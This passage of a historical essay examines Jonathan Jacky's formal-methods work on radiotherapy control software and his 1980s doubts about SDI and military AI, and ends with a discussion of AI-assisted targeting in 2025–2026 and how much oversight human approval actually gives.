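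The method would probably have helped with one of the two known Therac-25 errors. A designer who wrote the invariant "if the beam is on, the turntable position matches the beam settings" would have stated the condition that the program failed to check at Tyler. The Yakima error existed only in the code, where a counter that went up by one had to fit into one byte and so eventually returned to zero. Numbers in Z have no upper limit, so an analysis of the specification would have missed it. Jacky's team relied on code inspections and testing to find errors of that kind.

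### The record of the 1999 program

Jacky and colleagues do not say how many hours the project took. The first volume of requirements appeared in December 1990 and the formal specification in December 1995, and the program was first used to treat patients in July 1999. The requirements fill 343 pages. The program has 15,786 lines of code, and the test data and scripts have about twice as many.

The team recorded every change to the program and noted which ones corrected errors:

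| Phase | Began | Fields delivered | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on a desktop computer | October 1996 | None | 126 |
| Simulation | January 1998 | None | 57 |
| Evaluation on the therapy machine | February 1998 | 582 | 27 |
| Acceptance test | April 1999 | 403 | 8 |
| Initial use with patients | July 1999 | 2,015 | 6 |
| Routine use, to April 2001 | November 1999 | 7,165 | 4 |

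A field is one beam from one direction, and a patient may receive several in a session. The ten errors found after July 1999 amount to about 0.6 per thousand lines of code. The same department's earlier treatment planning program had 2.1 per thousand, and the team credits formal methods, and possibly its automated tests, with the improvement. The rate may also have fallen because the programmers had more experience by then and had deliberately kept the control program small.

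None of the ten errors caused an incorrect treatment. The worst led the program to record the wrong dose or the wrong number of treatments, and therapists noticed on the first day. The program also crashed twelve times just after the beam turned off, probably because of an error the team never found and so did not count. These crashes made the program less reliable but did not endanger anyone, because the designers had assumed it would crash sometimes.

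The absence of incorrect treatments is encouraging, but 9,180 fields are not very many. If the true rate were one dangerous error in every 3,000 fields, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 9,180. The Therac-25 delivered more fields than that before its first known overdose.

The facility as a whole has a longer record, with no major incident in about thirty years, and in 2013 Jacky called this history the strongest evidence that the design was sound. That is a fair claim about the division between hardware and software, which stayed the same throughout. The record is less convincing as evidence for the software, which the facility replaced completely in 1999 and again in the 2010s. The people who built and maintained the machine wrote most of these accounts. They are candid about crashes and errors, but they describe one unusual machine with an exceptionally careful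 staff, and there is no similar machine built without a formal specification for comparison.

### What the 2016 study found

Computer scientists at the University of Washington examined the machine more closely when the CNTS team wrote its third control program. *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers* (Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues, 2016) describes their effort to check one property: the beam must turn off if any setting moves outside its prescribed tolerance during treatment, unless the operator has overridden the check. Jacky was a co-author, so this was not an independent audit, but most of the other co-authors came from outside the clinic.

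They first built a mathematical model of the whole system, including the relays and the network. A program then searched the model for any sequence of up to ten events that would break the rule. This showed what each component had to do for the system to be safe. For example, the search found that a lost network message could leave the beam on, so the safety argument depended on the network losing no messages.

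The researchers then checked the components. They wrote a tool for the new control program that either proves a property for every possible input or produces an example that violates it. Other tools checked the logic controller and its connection to the program. The whole check took less than an hour on a laptop, and the model and tools totaled only 2,700 lines of code.

The most alarming error concerned the gantry, the rotating structure that aims the beam. The program should have treated 0 and 360 degrees as the same angle, but because of an arithmetic mistake, it treated any two angles equally far from 180 degrees as the same. It would have accepted a gantry at 200 degrees when the prescribed angle was 160, so the beam could have entered the patient from the wrong direction. The CNTS engineers found this themselves early in the program's first production run. They told the researchers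 only that a bug involved the gantry angle, and the tool then found a case that showed it.

A second problem, unknown to the engineers, was that the control program worked only because a library function it used did not behave as documented. Installing a corrected version of the library might have left the beam on when it should have turned off. Testing the existing system would not have revealed this danger, because the program worked correctly with the uncorrected library.

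The study also found 59 references to records that did not exist in the program. Most were harmless, but three came from a misspelled name that would have kept the operator from seeing certain error messages. The results suggest that even a careful team with a good safety record, working by hand, had missed problems that a machine could find quickly.

The tools could not check everything. The original manufacturer had supplied the small computers that controlled the motors and measured the dose, and the CNTS engineers treated them as black boxes. The hard-wired interlocks, which were supposed to protect patients from software faults, existed only as a circuit diagram that no program could read. For these parts, an expert inspected the evidence and wrote a signed statement, so the final argument for safety still depended on human judgement.

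### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about software used to take so much work that few projects could consider them. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI systems can now write some proofs about software in a form that a computer can check. Such a proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a given size. Attempting a proof can also expose bugs, because the proof cannot succeed until someone fixes them.

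Jacky's team found proof tedious and did most of it by eye, completing formal proofs for only a few pages of code. If an AI system can write the proofs and a simple program can check them, a small hospital group could prove that all of its code obeys the specification. A proof about the code could also catch an error like the one in the Yakima counter, if it modelled the counter's one-byte limit.

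Someone still has to decide what to prove. Almost every program should avoid memory errors, so a researcher can ask for that proof without knowing much about what the program is for. Writing a rule about collimator leaves requires knowing the treatment and the machine. An AI system may be able to help write it, but someone has to establish that the variable called "actual" gives the leaf's real position.

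Suppose AECL had proved that the Therac-25's program always stopped the beam when the measured dose reached the prescribed dose. At Tyler, the saturated ion chambers registered only a small fraction of the real dose, so the program could have followed the proven rule exactly and still delivered the overdose. To find that error, someone would have had to test the chambers in a far stronger beam than the designers expected.

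## From medical machines to weapons: Jacky's doubts about military AI

In June 1985 Jacky joined the argument over SDI's software. A physicist who doubts an ion chamber can test it in a stronger beam, but nobody could test a defence against thousands of nuclear missiles that way. Much of the argument was about how much this mattered.

The project needed a great deal of software. A speaker in *Star Wars* (1986), a published discussion of its politics, said the defence would have to stop anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of warheads at once. A program would have to coordinate all the sensors and weapons while the Soviets tried to confuse them. Estimates of its length ran from ten to thirty million lines, at least 600 times as long as the program Jacky's team later wrote for the CNTS. Early critics had concentrated on the lasers and particle beams. Time's *Computers* reported that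 they had largely overlooked the software until recently, which fits Jacky's belief that the *Atlantic* article was the first popular account of the problem.

Jacky's 1987 chapter dealt with the Strategic Computing Program, which relied more openly on artificial intelligence. The program had something for each of the armed services, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. Air Force pilots would get a computerised assistant, naval commanders programs to help them run a battle, and the Army vehicles that drove themselves. The original plan also set targets for the underlying technology. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* mentions one of them, understanding speech in real time with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Jacky later called the predictions of the period "wide-eyed".

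Much of the AI on offer consisted of rules that programmers had drawn from human experts. Parnas, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, objected that programmers developed such systems by trial and error, adding a rule whenever the old ones did not cover a case. The resulting programs were hard to predict, which made them a poor basis for a weapon that has to work the first time.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

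Jacky's most specific comments on AI in weapons are in a post to the RISKS Digest (1987) that March. *US News and World Report* had run a cover story on "smart" weapons, and Jacky complained that it mixed up three different things:

- **Precision-guided weapons.** A soldier picks the target and guides the weapon all the way to it, for instance by shining a laser on it. Jacky thought these often worked well, although the soldier might have to stay exposed during the whole flight.
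- **"Fire and forget" weapons.** A soldier picks the target and the weapon finds its own way there. This is much harder, and the best examples homed in on something conspicuous, such as a radar beacon.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The weapon picks the target. Jacky had "a lot of trouble with this one".

The magazine described a bomb that would carry a stick-figure picture of a target, such as a railway bridge, and fly until it detected a match. Jacky doubted that computers could interpret images well enough, and wondered whether the reporter had taken the idea from DARPA's speculative 1983 plan. He also asked whether SADARM's sensors could tell a tank from a truck. SADARM was an artillery shell that released small weapons on parachutes to search for armoured vehicles.

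Jacky's main complaint was that the article set one expert's opinion against another's, when it ought to be possible to design tests that would show who was right. This position is more moderate than the headline "Won't Compute" suggests, and for some of these weapons the test results contradicted his doubts. Jacky had vaguely heard that AMRAAM, a fire-and-forget missile for fighter aircraft, was in serious trouble, but it entered service in 1991 and became a standard weapon. American artillery fired SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003. But engineers could fire these weapons at targets on a range, see what went wrong and try again.

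### Could anyone know that SDI would work?

Two critics and two supporters discussed this question in a debate at MIT that Jacky reported in autumn 1985. Bowyer, in *Video Review*, summarises a recording of it. Parnas, who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel in June, said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and long-standing critic of AI, argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications they cannot know in advance. Charles Seitz, who had designed an early parallel computer, replied that the answer depended heavily on how the designers organised the system, and sketched a hierarchical design. Danny Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become an asset.

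John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was preparing a broader defence that summer. His notes list "Atlantic" next to Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, so Jacky's article had probably reached him. In his drafts, *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy argues that no law of computer science limits the size of a program that people can make reliable. He says programmers could test the software in simulated battles harder than any real one, and use computer-checked proofs to show that parts of it were correct. He also argues that nobody could know how long the program would be, because nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons, and that a missile defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

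McCarthy's best example was the telephone network. He wrote that AT&T's switching software was about as long as the program SDI was expected to need, and more complex. It worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

But the telephone network carries real calls every day, so engineers can watch it and correct it. If a call fails, the caller dials again, and nobody designs calls to defeat the exchange. The success of the telephone software shows that people can build very large programs, which some critics had seemed to deny. It is much weaker evidence that a program will work when its first real use is a battle against people who have spent years planning to deceive it.

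Supporters also hoped to avoid one gigantic program by dividing the work among many stations that could fight more or less independently. Designers could test a single station much more thoroughly than the whole system, and losing one would not stop the others. According to a press report, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Parnas said his criticisms applied to decentralised designs too. Cohen and Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, vigorously disagreed. *Star Wars* presents the choice as a dilemma, because testing a central system would take a simulated world war, while a decentralised one would give up some of the coordination that made it effective.

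A further problem arises if the stations share software. Suppose 10,000 warheads have to pass three layers of defence, each of which misses one in ten. If the layers fail independently, about ten warheads get through, but this figure, like AECL's four in a billion, doesn't account for software. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that all three layers contain the same error and that the attack triggers it. About ten warheads still get through in 19 wars out of 20, but all 10,000 get through in the other. The average rises from 10 to about 510, almost entirely because of the shared error, and adding layers that run the same code would barely reduce it.

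A later example was the failure of AT&T's long-distance network on 15 January 1990. One switch reset itself after a minor fault and sent messages to neighbouring switches when it returned to service. Because of an error in a recent update, two messages arriving very close together could crash a neighbour, which then recovered and sent out messages of its own. The trouble spread through all 114 switches and lasted about nine hours. It was a timing error, as at Tyler, and the network's decentralised design did not protect it because every switch was running the same program.

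The supporters had a better reply to the demand for realistic tests. Henry Spencer (1991), a regular contributor to the RISKS Digest, pointed out that nobody had ever evaluated any nuclear war-fighting system under nuclear attack, including those that people credited with keeping the peace for forty years. If the lack of a realistic trial rules out SDI, it seems to rule out the existing deterrent as well. I think the two differ mostly in what each has to achieve.

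SDI was supposed to make missiles obsolete, which meant stopping nearly all of them, whereas a deterrent works if the attacker fears that some of the missiles will arrive. McCarthy partly defended SDI as a modest addition to deterrence, a role that required much less proof that it would work.

### Motives on both sides

Jacky distrusted the Strategic Computing Program's defenders partly because the military funded them. A scientist whose laboratory depended on DARPA grants had an obvious reason not to call the agency's plans unrealistic. Finn and DuPont (2020) describe in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* how military money dominated American computer science, and some researchers took jobs at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto to avoid depending on it. Jacky's chapter presents DARPA as having changed from a benevolent sponsor of general research into a "militant and politicized"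 one.

McCarthy made the opposite accusation, that the critics were going beyond their competence to help a political cause. The critics did have a political cause. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had grown out of fear of nuclear war, and its members debated whether to present their objections as moral or purely technical. Jacky (1989) recommended *Computers in Battle* to an online military forum, calling it "quite partisan" but extremely thoroughly researched, and acknowledged having written one of the chapters. The motives on either side are a good reason to check their claims about the software, but they don't show whether it would have worked.

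### Did the hospital work lead to the doubts about weapons?

| Date | Medical machines | Computers and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | Jacky starts work in radiation oncology; the CNTS treats its first patients | Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility forms; SDI and Strategic Computing begin |
| June 1985 | First known Therac-25 overdose | Jacky's *Atlantic* article; Parnas resigns |
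| Autumn 1985 | | Jacky's report on the MIT debate |
| January 1986 | | Jacky posts in RISKS Digest discussions of SDI |
| June 1986 | Jacky reads about the Tyler overdoses and posts the same day | |
| March 1987 | | Jacky's post on "smart" weapons |
| 1987 | | Jacky's chapter on Strategic Computing |
| 1989–1990 | Jacky's articles on software that endangers lives | |

Five years of writing hospital software would have taught Jacky that programs contain errors, and this could have shaped the 1985 article. But Jacky's own account of the article does not mention the hospital, and many people with no connection to medicine were reaching the same conclusion. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published a critical assessment of Strategic Computing in Computers and People (1985) at almost the same time as Jacky's article. Lin's paper on missile defence software is also from June 1985.

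There is little sign that the Therac-25 accidents had strengthened Jacky's views by 1987. When he wrote the March 1987 post, which asked how a weapon could recognise its target, he had known about the Tyler deaths for nine months. He did not mention the Therac-25 there or on the page where he later collected the weapons articles.

A shared view of software best explains the record. Jacky wrote for the newsletter of a group whose members expected both military programmes to produce software with dangerous errors. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at Jacky's own university, had worked with colleagues for about five years to gather material on computers and nuclear war for another chapter of *Computers in Battle*. Parnas also reasoned about medical and military software in the same way, asking why the Therac-25 had accepted inconsistent instructions.

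Jacky's concerns about weapons may even have influenced his writing on medical machines. He was already posting about SDI in the RISKS Digest five months before the Tyler story appeared, so he had an audience for the story and a general argument that it fit.

### How far the comparison holds

The argument from therapy machines to weapons can be good whatever its origin. The Therac-25 had worked tens of thousands of times before its first known overdose, and a missile defence would have had no comparable record. After the overdoses at Tyler, a physicist and an operator could keep working at the console until they reproduced the fault, but there might be nobody left to do this after a nuclear war, or any reason to do it.

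Hardware interlocks would also have been less help. An interlock is useful when recognising the danger is easier than doing the job. A switch can detect that the X-ray target is out of place without any information about the patient's cancer. A safeguard that stops a weapon from firing at the wrong object has to identify the object, which is the difficult part of the weapon's own job. Simpler limits can still help, such as confining a weapon to a small area or making it disarm itself after a few minutes.

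A therapy machine is safe with its beam off, but switching off a missile defence is safe only in peacetime, and the system might have only minutes to determine whether an attack was under way. A human operator could approve each decision, but would depend on the same computers for information.

In other ways the comparison is weaker. The Therac-25 did harm that would not have happened without it. If SDI had failed to stop a missile, the missile would have landed as it would have with no defence, so this would mainly be a failure of reliability rather than safety. It becomes a safety problem if leaders take greater risks because they trust the system, or if the system fires when there is no attack. A defence that stopped half the missiles might save millions of people, whereas no hospital would use a machine that gave only half its patients the right dose.

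The Therac-25 project was also unusually badly managed, so its failure does not show that a large, well-funded team would make the same mistakes.

The failure of an actual missile defence provides closer evidence. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that the battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One-tenth has no exact binary form, so the program lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each count. After 100 hours the error had reached a third of a second, enough to make the program search the wrong part of the sky for the Scud.

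The designers had expected crews to run the battery for only a few hours at a time. Israeli users had noticed the drift two weeks earlier, and the corrected program reached Dhahran the day after the deaths. This supports Jacky's side, because real use exposed an assumption that testing had missed, and engineers could correct the software only because the war lasted more than one battle. But it also shows that a missile defence with faulty software can stay in use and be improved if the attacks are small enough to survive.

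### What Strategic Computing had produced by 1993

Strategic Computing ran for ten years and cost about a billion dollars. The standard history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), concludes that the program produced important technology but never achieved machine intelligence. The program funded much of the early work on computers with thousands of processors, such as the Connection Machine, and helped advance speech recognition. By 1987 its robotic vehicle could follow a test road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, far short of what an army would need in battle.

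Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money. Salisbury (2020) asks in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* whether small advances are worth billions of dollars. Judged by the programme's own timetable, Jacky's doubts about the claims for AI were right. The programme's outcome is weaker evidence that its goals were impossible, since parallel computers and speech recognition later became part of the technology that met many of them.

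### Military AI in 2025 and 2026

Computers can now recognise objects in ways that Jacky thought out of reach in 1987. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A drone that can follow its target through the last part of the flight no longer needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. In Jacky's terms, most of these drones are fire-and-forget weapons, because a pilot still picks the target. They also get thousands of realistic trials, which SDI could not have had.

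Militaries also use AI to help choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-based Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

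Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (*Outlook India*, September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *The Next Web* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

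A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten people had shared the checking around the clock, each could have spent about 14 minutes on a target. Planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war, so the actual time per target could be much higher. But the pace shows why requiring a human to approve each strike does not ensure that anyone checks carefully.

If the intelligence was out of date, the software may have worked as its designers intended. People have made the same mistake without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed old maps. To show that Maven made such errors more likely, investigators would need to compare its error rate across all its targets with the rate human planners would have had without it.

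Minab therefore does not support Jacky's 1980s forecast that the technology would not work, since Maven evidently worked well enough for an army to fight a war with it. If the officials' account is correct, people relied on it too much, as the staff at Yakima had relied on AECL's assurances. Jacky's request for tests in place of expert opinion applies more directly here than his forecast does, and the Pentagon has the records needed to meet it.
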